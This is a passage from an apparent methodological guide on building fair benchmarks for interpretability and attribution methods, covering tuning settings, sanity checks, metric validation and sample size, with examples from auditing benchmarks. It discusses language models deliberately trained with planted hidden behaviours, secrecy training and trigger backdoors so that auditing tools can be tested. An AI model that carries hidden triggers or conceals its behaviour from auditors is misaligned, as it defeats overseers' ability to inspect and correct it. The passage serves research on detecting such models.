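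| Remedy | Plant each behaviour in several ways, at equal strength | Check each model against the original before testing tools |

Both could be true of the same model, since careful training might remove the traces that activation oracles pick up while preserving the abilities that make the logit lens readable. The errors may therefore affect tools differently, so builders cannot assume that the errors cancel out or leave the ranking unchanged.

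The first finding means that a benchmark needs more than one training method, however many behaviours it includes. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods and base models, including distilled models, and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour. Builders should also publish results for each training method separately. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on some document-trained models and hurt on models with KTO training, which an overall average would hide.

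The second finding means that builders should test a planted model's general abilities as well as its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, and they advise against mixing in general chat data by default, because it made the reasoning of their medical models less natural. They also suggest blending the planted model's weights $W_p$ with the original's $W_0$:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_p$$

Setting $q = 1$ keeps the planted model unchanged, and $q = 0$ restores the original. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but was too weak to use at 0.6 or below. Lower values of $q$ brought medical accuracy closer to the original model's, so builders can look for the lowest value that preserves the behaviour.

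Neither finding justifies choosing models because tools fail on them. A tool can score low because the behaviour is well hidden or because the model is broken, and the score alone doesn't show which. Builders should decide which models are sound before they run any tools.

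## Giving each method a fair trial: settings, variants and effort

Every explanation method has settings that the evaluator must choose, such as the starting input for integrated gradients, the layer for Grad-CAM, and the number of altered copies of the input for LIME. A benchmark can therefore score only particular configurations of a method. If Grad-CAM scores higher than integrated gradients, other settings might have reversed the order.

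### One method, four results

In their search for planted triggers, Casper and colleagues ran feature visualization in four versions, which differed in two choices.

The first choice was which units of the network the images should activate. Two versions used the output unit for the trigger's wrong label, and the other two used ten units from the layer before the output. To find these, the team doubled each unit's activation in turn on ordinary images and kept the ten that raised the label's output most.

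The second choice was how the software represents the image while adjusting it. A Fourier version adjusts the strength of wave patterns of different widths. The alternative adjusts a small network that outputs a colour for each position in the image.

| Unit visualized | Fourier version | Small-network version |
|---|---|---|
| Output unit | Little sign of working | Among the four best of the nine methods |
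| Ten inner units | Little sign of working | Worse than the output unit |

If the team had tested only the Fourier versions, it would have concluded that feature visualization does not help people find triggers, whereas testing only the best version would have made it look like one of the most useful methods available. Averaging over all four versions would understate how useful the method is to someone who can choose the best one.

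The team also put more work into some methods than others. TABOR's developers had used it on triggers of a few pixels, so Casper and colleagues first reproduced those results, then tuned the settings for their larger triggers and loosened them further for the style triggers. For the 16 attribution methods, they used off-the-shelf implementations from Captum, a popular software library. TABOR's failure is therefore stronger evidence against it than a low score is against a method like LIME, which might have improved with similar effort.

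### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. Each test image is a two-by-two grid of photographs from different classes, and the network recognizes the class of each photograph with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is the share of all positive attribution that falls in that class's quarter of the grid. A map with evenly spread attribution scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

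People usually run Grad-CAM on a network's last convolutional layer, but gradient times input and integrated gradients on the pixels. With these settings, Grad-CAM looked far better than the other two, which put positive scores outside the right quarter almost as often as inside it. When the team ran all three on the last convolutional layer, they performed about equally well. When it ran Grad-CAM on the pixels, the median score fell below 0.25. The apparent gap between the three methods therefore came almost entirely from the choice of layer. The team found the same pattern on smaller networks in its earlier paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022).

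For many networks, simple algebra explains why the gap disappears. Suppose the network averages each grid $A^k$ of its last convolutional layer over all $Z$ cells and then takes a weighted sum:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every cell of grid $k$, so Grad-CAM's weight for that grid is also $w_k/Z$. If we add up gradient times input over the grids, both methods give position $(i,j)$ the same score:

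$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Integrated gradients also gives this score if it starts from zero activations, because the formula is linear. Grad-CAM additionally sets negative values to zero, but the grid test ignores negative values. Five of the seven networks in the study average their last grids this way, so the three methods are the same calculation on those networks.

Other differences between methods remained. At every layer, RISE localized poorly, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well with one choice of its rules.

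Running every method on the last layer produces maps that explain only the network's final step, not how the network computed the input to that step from the pixels. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between explaining more of the network and getting a map that clearly picks out objects. A benchmark should therefore test each method at several layers and state the layer next to every score.

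### Small changes with large effects

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring a finished map can greatly change its score. On the VGG19 network, pixel-level integrated gradients blurred with a wide filter beat Grad-CAM on the last layer.

For example, suppose the pixels in the correct quarter score 3, −1, 3 and −1, and the pixels outside it score 3, −3, 3 and −3. The positive scores add up to 6 in each area, so the grid score is 0.5. If we blur the map by averaging the pixels within each area, every pixel in the correct quarter gets 1 and the rest get 0, so the grid score is 1. The unblurred map already contained this difference, but the grid score didn't reflect it because it counts only positive values.

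On ResNets, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. The team suspected batch normalization, a step that rescales activations inside the network, and found that blurring also no longer improved gradient times input when they used a VGG19 with that step. A setting that improves a method on one network may therefore not improve it on another.

LRP is even more sensitive. A setting called γ determines how much extra weight it gives to positive contributions as it works back through the layers. On the pixels, maps localized poorly with γ at 0.01 or below and well with γ at 0.1 or more. The team thinks high values work well because they preserve the signs of the last layer's scores, which already localize well. But high values do this by suppressing negative contributions, so tuning γ on this benchmark would reward a setting that leaves out part of what the network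 computes.

The boundaries between methods can also be arbitrary. Gradient times input is equivalent to LRP with particular rules, yet it has its own row in most tables.

### What each feature is compared with

Integrated gradients and SHAP both measure features against a baseline that users must choose. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new version of integrated gradients and tests it with three baseline images on 500 ImageNet photographs. The score combines insertion and deletion, and higher is better. Guided integrated gradients, an older version, follows a different path from the baseline image to the photograph.

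| Method | All zeros | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each column ranks the methods differently. The new method leads ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189 when the starting image is zeros, the paper's default, but by only 0.010 with blurred photographs. The paper reasonably presents its method's stability as an advantage, but a reader who saw only the first column would greatly overestimate how much the new method adds for someone willing to change the starting image.

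SHAP's equivalent choice is the background data, the set of cases that supplies values for absent features. In the earlier example, a person's capital is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and the investor put in 1,000 and 50. If the investments in the background data average 900 and 10, the SHAP scores are 105 and 400. If they average 200 and 45, the scores are 840 and 50, and the first investment becomes the more important one.

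The size of the background sample also matters, but in a different way. Suppose the second investment has a standard deviation of 30 in the background group, and the software draws 25 investors from it. The second score then has a standard error of

$$\frac{10 \times 30}{\sqrt{25}} = 60$$

A larger sample makes this error smaller, so builders can sensibly tune the sample size. The choice of group changes what the score means, and tuning cannot show which group is right. If the benchmark's question specifies a comparison, such as "compared with the average applicant", every method should use it. If it doesn't, each comparison should be a separate entry. Otherwise each team can pick whichever comparison scores best, and the benchmark will be comparing answers to different questions.

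Developers' advice does not always settle which setting to use. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting input that contains no signal and gets a near-zero output, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros for every word. Lee and colleagues instead used a blank token, which they considered more natural for text, and integrated gradients came last of five methods on their language model with a planted trigger word. They suspect the cause is the straight path the method takes from the starting input to the real one, because the points between two words have no meaning. The choice of starting input could also have contributed, and a second run with zeros would have helped to separate the two explanations.

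Some fields have no obvious neutral input. Higgs and colleagues note that for a weather model it could be a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the purpose. An average may also be a state that the system never reaches. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a popular alternative, which is to average integrated gradients over many starting inputs, usually drawn from the data. This makes any single starting input less important, but someone still has to choose which data to draw from.

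### Errors in the software

Two implementations of the same method can compute different things. Lee and colleagues found this when they tested Captum's version of DeepLIFT on one of their hand-built networks. The network adds up the evidence for each class, then converts the totals into probabilities. Some features add the same amount to every class's total, so they cannot affect the probabilities, and a correct explanation gives them no credit.

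DeepLIFT's average error on this test was 62.9, while every other method in the comparison had an error of 0.000. DeepLIFT's developers had recommended explaining the totals rather than the probabilities, then normalizing the scores by subtracting each feature's average contribution across all classes. If a feature adds 2 to every class's total, its average contribution is 2, so its normalized score is 0. Captum instead normalized the scores when users explained the probabilities, but not when they explained the totals.

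| How the team ran DeepLIFT | Average error |
|---|---|
| On the probabilities, as Captum does by default | 62.9 |
| On the totals, without normalizing | 0.991 |
| On the totals, with normalizing | 0.000 |

On ordinary networks trained for the same task, the default version's error was only 0.002, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would probably have missed the problem. Benchmark builders can first run every configuration on a few hand-built cases and investigate any method that fails where its formula implies it should succeed. They can also check that scores add up to the change in output when a method guarantees this, and compare the results with those from a second, independently written program.

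Choices that seem harmless can also matter. Lee and colleagues tried LIME with both a plain linear model and lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. On the hand-built network where a flag cancels a number, LIME's error was 0.179 with the plain model and 0.092 with lasso. Integrated gradients scored 0.175, so LIME did slightly worse than it with the plain model and much better with lasso.

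Some LRP rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so their results can depend on details such as whether the software merges a normalization step with the layer next to it. Builders should publish the code and version number with every score, because a method's name is not enough to reproduce the result.

### Four ways to choose settings

| Policy | What the score estimates | Main cost |
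|---|---|---|
| Developers' defaults | What users get if they change nothing | Penalizes methods whose defaults suit other data |
| Equal tuning budget | What users get for a fixed amount of work | No unit of work is fair to every method |
| Best version anyone has found | The most a method is known to achieve | Favours popular methods and overstates the winner |
| All versions | How much the settings matter | Needs many runs and gives no single score |

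Testing methods with their default settings takes little effort and is hard to manipulate, and the results matter because many people never change the defaults. But some methods have no complete default. SHAP users, for example, have to supply the background data themselves. A library's default can also differ from what the method's developers recommended, as happened with DeepLIFT.

An equal budget can mean equal trials or equal computing time, and either can put some methods at a disadvantage. If each method gets 20 trials, a method with one setting can cover its whole range, while a method with ten settings can try only a small fraction of its combinations. If each gets the same computing time, slow methods get fewer trials. Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods on Lee and colleagues' language models, so they tested it on 100 texts instead of 1,000.

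Pando, the benchmark of language models with hidden decision rules, combines the last two policies. Zhong and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants, put the best of each family in their main results, and published the rest in an appendix. On models without explanations, in two of the three scenarios, five versions of the sparse autoencoder tool had accuracies between 72.3% and 74.5%, compared with 74.0% for an investigator with no tool. The negative result is much more convincing than it would be with only one version, because none of the five beat the comparison by more than half a point.

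A range depends on which versions people include, and a few absurd settings make any method look unstable. Benchmark builders should therefore list the permitted values in advance and limit them to ones that a competent user might choose.

### The best of twenty

When many configurations are tried, the best score is usually higher than that configuration's true performance. Each measured score is true performance plus some noise, and the noise has usually raised the top score.

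Suppose $n$ configurations are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise. Measured in standard deviations, the noise in the best score averages

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \varphi(z)\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$.

| Configurations tried | Average excess in the best score |
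|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

For example, if every configuration succeeds half the time and the benchmark has 100 cases, each configuration's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 20 configurations will then score about 59% on average, although its true success rate is 50%. An equally good method with only one configuration will appear to trail by about nine points on average.

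The configurations usually run on the same cases, so an easy set of cases raises all their scores together. If the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. When $\rho = 0.75$, the best of 20 scores is still 0.93 standard deviations too high on average.

Choosing settings on one set of cases and reporting the score on another solves this problem. Any luck in the first set of scores does not carry over to the new cases, so the winner's score there is right on average. That score is noisier, though, because it comes from fewer cases. In this example, using half of a benchmark's 200 cases for tuning raises the standard deviation of the final score from 3.5 to 5 points.

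The two sets must also differ in whatever the setting is meant to generalize across. New photographs containing the same smiley trigger would not show whether a setting works on other triggers. When Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent search for improvements on Pando, they let it tune only on car-buying models without explanations. Its final version beat the best existing method by 2.0 points on those models, by 1.4 points in the other two scenarios and by 0.8 points on models with misleading explanations. The confidence intervals are too wide to prove that the lead shrank, but a smaller lead on new cases is what one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to the tuning cases.

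AuditBench separates development from testing less completely. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models and included those 12 in their published results by behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did much better than chat alone on one of the 12, the model trained on documents to express scepticism about AI regulation. Because that model was used in development, the result is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on behaviours its developers had never seen. All 12 had the milder secrecy training, and white-box tools did worse than chat alone on models with the stronger kind. The secrecy training itself may well explain this, but separate results for the other 44 models would make it easier to tell whether it does.

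### Equal inputs or equal budgets

Researchers also disagree about how much effort a method should get during the test. Pando gives every method the same ten cases and passes all the tool outputs to the same language model with the same instructions. If one tool does better, the difference must therefore come from its output.

AuditBench lets each tool work in its own way. For Petri, the automated tester, Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 starting instructions to run conversations with each model and kept the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. They gave sparse autoencoders activations from 50 generic prompts. Zhong and colleagues criticize such benchmarks for not limiting the number of black-box queries, since a black-box tool may then win simply by making more queries.

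The results support this concern only in part. Despite its large budget, Petri led to a lower success rate than chat alone (30.9% compared with 35.5%). Its standard instructions mostly direct it to look for dramatic sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve, so most of the extra conversations looked for the wrong things. But the three best tools beat chat only when they used a helper model's prompts, and sparse autoencoders had no such helper. The missing experiment is to run sparse autoencoders on the helper's prompts. If their success rate then rose as much as that of the black-box tools, the difference would be due to effort rather than the kind of access.

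The white-box tools took a different kind of effort. The team spent time developing several stages of filtering because the tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the investigator. Counting only prompts would miss this work. Counting the investigator's 25,000 tokens would also miss it, because they exclude everything the tools return.

One argument for AuditBench's approach is that real auditors don't have to give every tool the same ten inputs. If a tool gets better with more prompts and prompts are easy to run, that is an advantage, and Pando's design removes it. Equal inputs can also handicap a tool in less obvious ways. Pando's methods cannot choose informative cases, and the team had to cut the circuit-tracing output to about 200,000 tokens to fit it into the investigator's context window.

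Giving every method the same inputs tests whether a tool's output contains useful information that the model's answers lack, while giving every method the same budget helps an auditor decide what to spend money on. On Pando, gradients help most when there are few examples, so an auditor who can cheaply collect 50 examples may not need gradients. A benchmark can cover both by fixing the inputs in one test, then setting a budget for each method in a second test and plotting success against cost.

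### A rule for new entries

Much of the progress described in this section came from using old methods differently, although most benchmarks invite new ones. Blurring made integrated gradients competitive with Grad-CAM. With a helper model, text completion became AuditBench's best tool. In the follow-up competition on planted triggers, the entry that Casper and colleagues reported as a new record was an improved version of an existing method. If only new methods count, researchers have a reason to rename old ones. For instance, gradient times input on the last layer had already appeared as "DetGrad-CAM".

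A better rule would accept any configuration that meets these conditions:

1. The team submits code that runs without manual steps, and names the method that the entry builds on.
2. The team chooses all settings on the public tuning cases, and reports how many configurations it tried and what they cost.
3. The organizers run the entry on hidden cases, next to the parent method's default version and its best earlier version.
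4. The entry counts as a contribution if it beats both by a margin that the organizers set in advance.
5. Each team gets only a few submissions, because every run on the hidden cases is another chance to be lucky.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the results might look. With about 300 hidden cases, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points. The last column gives the range of scores over all the configurations tried, which the organizers also run on the hidden cases.

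| Entry | Configurations tried | Default | Tuned | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 | 41% | 54% | 30% to 60% |
| Method A with blurring (new entry) | 5 | 63% | 65% | 60% to 68% |
| Method B | 20 | 52% | 51% | 45% to 57% |

Method B is a better choice than the original method A for someone who won't change any settings, but the two are too close to separate for someone who will tune them. The blurred version beats the best earlier version of method A by 11 points, which would count as a contribution under any reasonable margin, even though the underlying method is old.

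Noise alone would spread the scores of 20 equally good configurations about as widely as method B's, since 1.87 standard errors on either side of 51% gives 45% to 57%. Method B's 57% is therefore no reason to recommend the configuration that produced it. Method A's range is far too wide to be noise, so anyone who uses method A needs to know which settings produced the 54%.

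## Checking that the benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark will produce a ranking even if its scores do not measure what its builders intended, so they should test the benchmark before using it to compare methods. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Methods that ought to lose

The first check is to score trivial comparators alongside real explanation methods. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) did this for 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They scored nine real attribution methods and three dummies that don't use the network: a map of random numbers, an edge detector, and a bright spot in the middle of every image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a third on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

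None of the six metrics meant to measure faithfulness consistently ranked all three dummies low. On ResNet-50, both pixel flipping and Selectivity, which removes patches instead of single pixels, gave the random map a good rank. Pixel flipping probably did so because scattered black pixels disrupt a network wherever they fall. Another metric, Monotonicity Arya, checks whether the network's confidence keeps rising as more important features are added. It ranked the bright spot best on one data set and worst on another.

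The team also repeated the faithfulness tests with four replacement values and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs of methods in the same order. For pixel flipping, $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2, so the two rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For Selectivity, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85, which means agreement on more than 92% of pairs. But Selectivity also ranked the random map well, which shows that a metric can produce consistent rankings that are wrong.

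Dummy explanation methods should not score badly on every metric. For example, the bright spot never moves, so it is perfectly robust but useless as an explanation. Benchmark builders should write down where each dummy should rank before they run anything, as in this table based on the team's expectations.

| Dummy | Faithfulness | Robustness to small input changes | Change after randomizing the network's weights |
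|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | Low | Low | High, but only because it changes every time |
| Edge detector | Low | Low | Low |
| Fixed bright spot | Low | High | Low |

Two of the three robustness metrics matched these expectations. The third, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, rated the edge detector among the best methods.

When a dummy explanation beats a real method, the metric may still be good, because the real method may be worse than the dummy. A dummy that highlights the middle of every image may cover pixels that the network uses, since photographers tend to put the subject there. A random map is drawn without regard to the subject's position, so its beating a real method is the clearest warning that the metric is bad.

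Comparators work best when they resemble real explanations in everything except their information about the model. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for tabular data, draws random scores from within the range of each method's own scores. For images, benchmark builders could also use the same method's map for a different photograph, which has the right smoothness and range but was not computed from the image being explained.

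### Damaging the network on purpose

The second check damages a network in a known way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should then change. Explanations from the gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same.

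In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training examples. These networks learned nothing about how digits relate to their labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the maps still resembled the originals after several rounds of randomization when the team ignored the signs of the scores, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when it kept them. For example, if the input is (3, 1, 0) and a linear model has weights 1, −1 and 1, gradient times input gives scores of 3, −1 and 0. If randomization flips every weight's sign, the scores become −3, 1 and 0. The absolute values stay the same because they equal the input values, but the signed ranking reverses.

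The test became popular as a way to rank methods, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against this use. Their first objection concerns SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the whole factor close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result, and noisy methods such as the gradient have an advantage.

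Their second objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves part of the model's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should assign it no importance before or after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and one group's activations are ten times as strong. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much.

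Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomized a single layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too, but the test penalizes that similarity.

Most of these researchers helped introduce layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly when the test is used to rank methods. Their mathematical arguments don't depend on their stake in that method. They accept the original idea that an explanation should respond to the model's weights, but recommend using the test only to pass or fail a method.

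Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the outcome also depends on the task. In their revised version of the test, each image contains two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another to name the digit, so a good method should highlight different objects for the two networks. The gradient and guided backpropagation both pass this version. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, found that results of the original test varied significantly across eight data sets. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 therefore doesn't show that it fails on every task or data set.

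Benchmark builders can detect noise that varies between runs by running each method twice on the unchanged network. If the two maps have a similarity of 0.95 and randomizing the weights lowers it to 0.10, the map responds to the weights. But if the similarity was already 0.10 before randomization, a score of 0.10 afterward is no evidence of that. This check misses the noise in methods like the gradient, which give the same noisy map every time.

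Benchmark builders can also use the randomized network to test the benchmark itself. They can take a method that passed the randomization test, compute its map on the randomized network, and score that map as an explanation of the trained network. A good faithfulness metric should usually score it below the method's map of the trained network. If it doesn't, the metric cannot detect that the map describes another model.

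### Testing the metric itself

The third check asks whether a metric stays steady when almost nothing has changed and moves when a lot has. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus for this. It alters either the input or the network's weights. A slight alteration, such as multiplying each weight by a number very close to 1, must leave the predicted class unchanged. A heavy alteration must change it. The tool then computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

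1. The average p-value from a statistical test that compares the metric's scores before and after slight alterations. A high value means no sign of a difference.
2. One minus the same average for heavy alterations, where the scores should differ.
3. The share of rank positions that stay the same after slight alterations, when the metric ranks several explanation methods on each image.
4. The share of scores that get worse after heavy alterations.

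The final score is the average of the four. The next table gives the results on ImageNet, averaged over changes to the input and the weights.

| Metric | Intended to measure | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Faithfulness | 0.698 |
| Weight randomization | Dependence on the weights | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | Simplicity | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.615 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.610 |
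| Random Logit | Dependence on the class explained | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of attribution on the object | 0.580 |
| Complexity | Simplicity | 0.562 |
| Pointing Game | Whether the top pixel is on the object | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.480 |

These scores look low partly because a score of 1 is very hard to reach. If slight alterations push a metric's scores up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric that is perfect in every other respect would then get (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

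The separate numbers are more useful than the average. When Faithfulness Correlation ranked three explanation methods, only about a third of the rank positions stayed the same after slight alterations. Shuffling three methods at random would also keep a third of the positions on average, so the metric's rankings on single images were no steadier than chance. An average over many images could be more stable.

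The Pointing Game has the opposite problem, since its scores got worse in only 3% to 20% of cases after heavy alterations. Hedström and colleagues suspect that when an object fills much of the picture, even a scattered map's top pixel is likely to land on it. They found that the scores responded better on a data set with smaller objects.

The heavy test can also penalize a good metric, because MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation on the altered network and scores it on that network. For example, if a metric compares an explanation's feature scores with the effect of removing each feature, occlusion correctly gets a perfect result on both networks. MetaQuantus would count the unchanged result against the metric. Scoring the altered network's explanation as if it explained the trained network avoids this problem.

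Pixel flipping has the highest MetaQuantus score in the table, but it is also one of the metrics that ranked Stassin and colleagues' random map well. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. Builders need both the MetaQuantus and random-map checks, since a metric can respond to disturbances as expected and still give good scores to maps that contain no information.

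### Separating causes that one score mixes

Several things can affect a single benchmark score. Stability tests, for example, alter an image slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. If the alteration also changes the prediction from "husky" to "wolf", the explanation should change too, so a low score may reflect a fragile network rather than a fragile explanation method.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) keeps only the altered images on which the network's top class stays the same. It tests four attribution methods on four networks and three data sets. Its score averages three kinds of similarity between the maps: overall appearance, the order of the attribution scores, and the overlap of the 100 highest-scoring entries. The table shows how much the filter removes.

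| Alteration | Average share of images kept | Range across networks and data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% | 0.0% to 88.1% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.6% |
| Brightness increased by half | 0.8% | 0.0% to 9.0% |
| Random noise | 34.5% | 0.0% to 94.4% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0.0% to 11.7% |

The filter therefore left almost no images for three of the five alterations. The paper acknowledges that its comparison of geometric and photometric changes is mostly a comparison of rotation and noise. Among the images that remained, Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every data set, scoring 0.722 on ImageNet compared with 0.457 for integrated gradients and 0.332 for LIME. The main results include only scores with the filter, so they do not show whether the filter changed the ranking.

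The retention figures also contradict each other. The paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest values in the table average only 40.8%. It also reports that every condition kept at least 553 images, although 0.6% of its largest data set (40,000 images) is only 240. The networks were also a poor match for the other two data sets, because the team did not train them on either. Until someone resolves these problems, FASS is better evidence that retention should be reported than it is of how stable any method is.

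The filter does not separate every cause of a difference between maps. If a shift moves an object's most important pixel from column 50 to column 70, correct maps of the two images will mark different columns. FASS will count this as a difference because it compares maps position by position. Builders should move the second map back before comparing. The problem affects Grad-CAM less because each cell of its 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide, which is more than the whole shift, so part of its lead may come from its coarse grid. The fixed bright spot would get a perfect stability score of 1, so a benchmark that tests stability also needs to test faithfulness.

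The model's output can change meaningfully even when its top class stays the same. If the network's confidence in "husky" falls from 95% to 40%, a different explanation may be correct. Builders can also require the confidence to stay within a set range, and should publish the results with and without each filter.

### Counting the right units

The fifth check is whether the benchmark has enough independent cases for its claims. In the survey on planted triggers, with 100 people per method, the standard error for one trigger was at most 0.05. But someone choosing a tool wants to know how it would do on other triggers, and some triggers are much harder than others. If the 12 success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of

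$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.09$$

Even unlimited participants would only reduce the standard error of the average from about 0.087 to 0.085, because nearly all of it comes from differences between triggers. It would be better to spread the same 1,200 answers over 48 triggers, with 25 people for each. The estimate for each trigger would be less precise, but the standard error of the average would fall to about 0.045.

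When two methods are tested on the same triggers, builders should calculate the difference in score for each trigger and use the spread of those differences to estimate the uncertainty in the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average over 12 triggers has a standard error of about 0.04. This is smaller than it would be if the two methods' scores were unrelated, because a trigger that is hard for one method is often hard for the other.

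In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tabular data sets. The models had similar average accuracies, from 0.79 to 0.83, and Thackshanaramana compared their SHAP scores only on cases where all five made the same prediction. The average rank correlation between SHAP scores was 0.676 for two tree-based models but 0.415 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

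In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, explanations of one tree-based model gave prior convictions as the main reason for a high-risk prediction, while explanations of the logistic regression gave age. Both explanations can be correct, because the models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The study used one SHAP estimator for the trees and another for the logistic regression, so part of the disagreement may come from the difference in estimators. With LIME, which worked the same way on every model, the gap on five data sets was 0.078, versus 0.261 with SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, which would hide some differences between models.

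Retraining the same kind of model can matter too. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.552. XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, gave identical explanations with different random seeds, probably because its default settings involve no random choices and the second run rebuilt the same model.

A benchmark that tests 10,000 photographs on one network has 10,000 observations of photographs but only one of networks. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.04 on that network, with a standard error of 0.002 across photographs. The benchmark's builders then train four more networks and find leads of −0.02, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.01. The average lead over all five networks is 0.014, with a standard error of 0.014 across networks, so neither method is clearly better.

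Which sample size matters depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to explain its one deployed model can test explanations of that model's predictions for many patients. A paper that recommends a method for image networks in general needs to test it across several training runs, architectures and data sets.

### Secret cases and scores near the limit

The last check is to keep some test cases secret, so that nobody can tune a method to them and no AI investigator can have been trained on the answers. Someone who develops none of the competing methods should therefore prepare and hold these cases.

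A lower score on the secret cases can mean that a team tuned its method too closely to the public ones, or that the secret cases are harder. Trivial baselines and old methods with fixed settings help show which. If they score about the same on both sets while a new entry drops from 70% to 50%, the new entry is probably overfitted. If they all drop by 20 points too, the secret set is harder.

Builders also need to watch for saturation, when several methods score so close to the maximum that the benchmark cannot separate them. The follow-up competition on planted triggers could not show which of its two top teams had the better approach, because both identified all four secret triggers. With only four triggers, it also left much uncertainty about how either approach would do on new ones. A tool with an independent 47% chance of identifying each trigger would still identify all four about 5%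 of the time.

Cases that no method solves don't help distinguish between methods either. No method solved the style triggers, so only eight of the 12 original triggers distinguished between methods. Builders should keep a few unsolved cases to detect progress, but report how many cases affect the ranking. They should also prepare secret cases in batches, because a batch can't be reused as a secret test once its answers are published.

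### When to stop publication

Builders should set numerical thresholds for these checks before they see any results. A ranking should not appear if any of the following happens:

| Check | Result that should stop publication |
|---|---|
| Trivial comparators | Random scores match or beat most real methods on a faithfulness metric |
| Known damage | Maps from a randomized network score as well for the trained network as the genuine maps do |
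| The metric itself | Alterations that leave the prediction unchanged reorder the methods about as much as chance would |
| Mixed causes | The winner changes when the builders separate the causes, or too few cases remain to tell |
| Units | The lead is no larger than its uncertainty across triggers, or across models if the claim is about models in general |
| Secret cases | The lead disappears on secret cases, or the top methods are all at the limit |

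## Reporting a ranking or a record of failures

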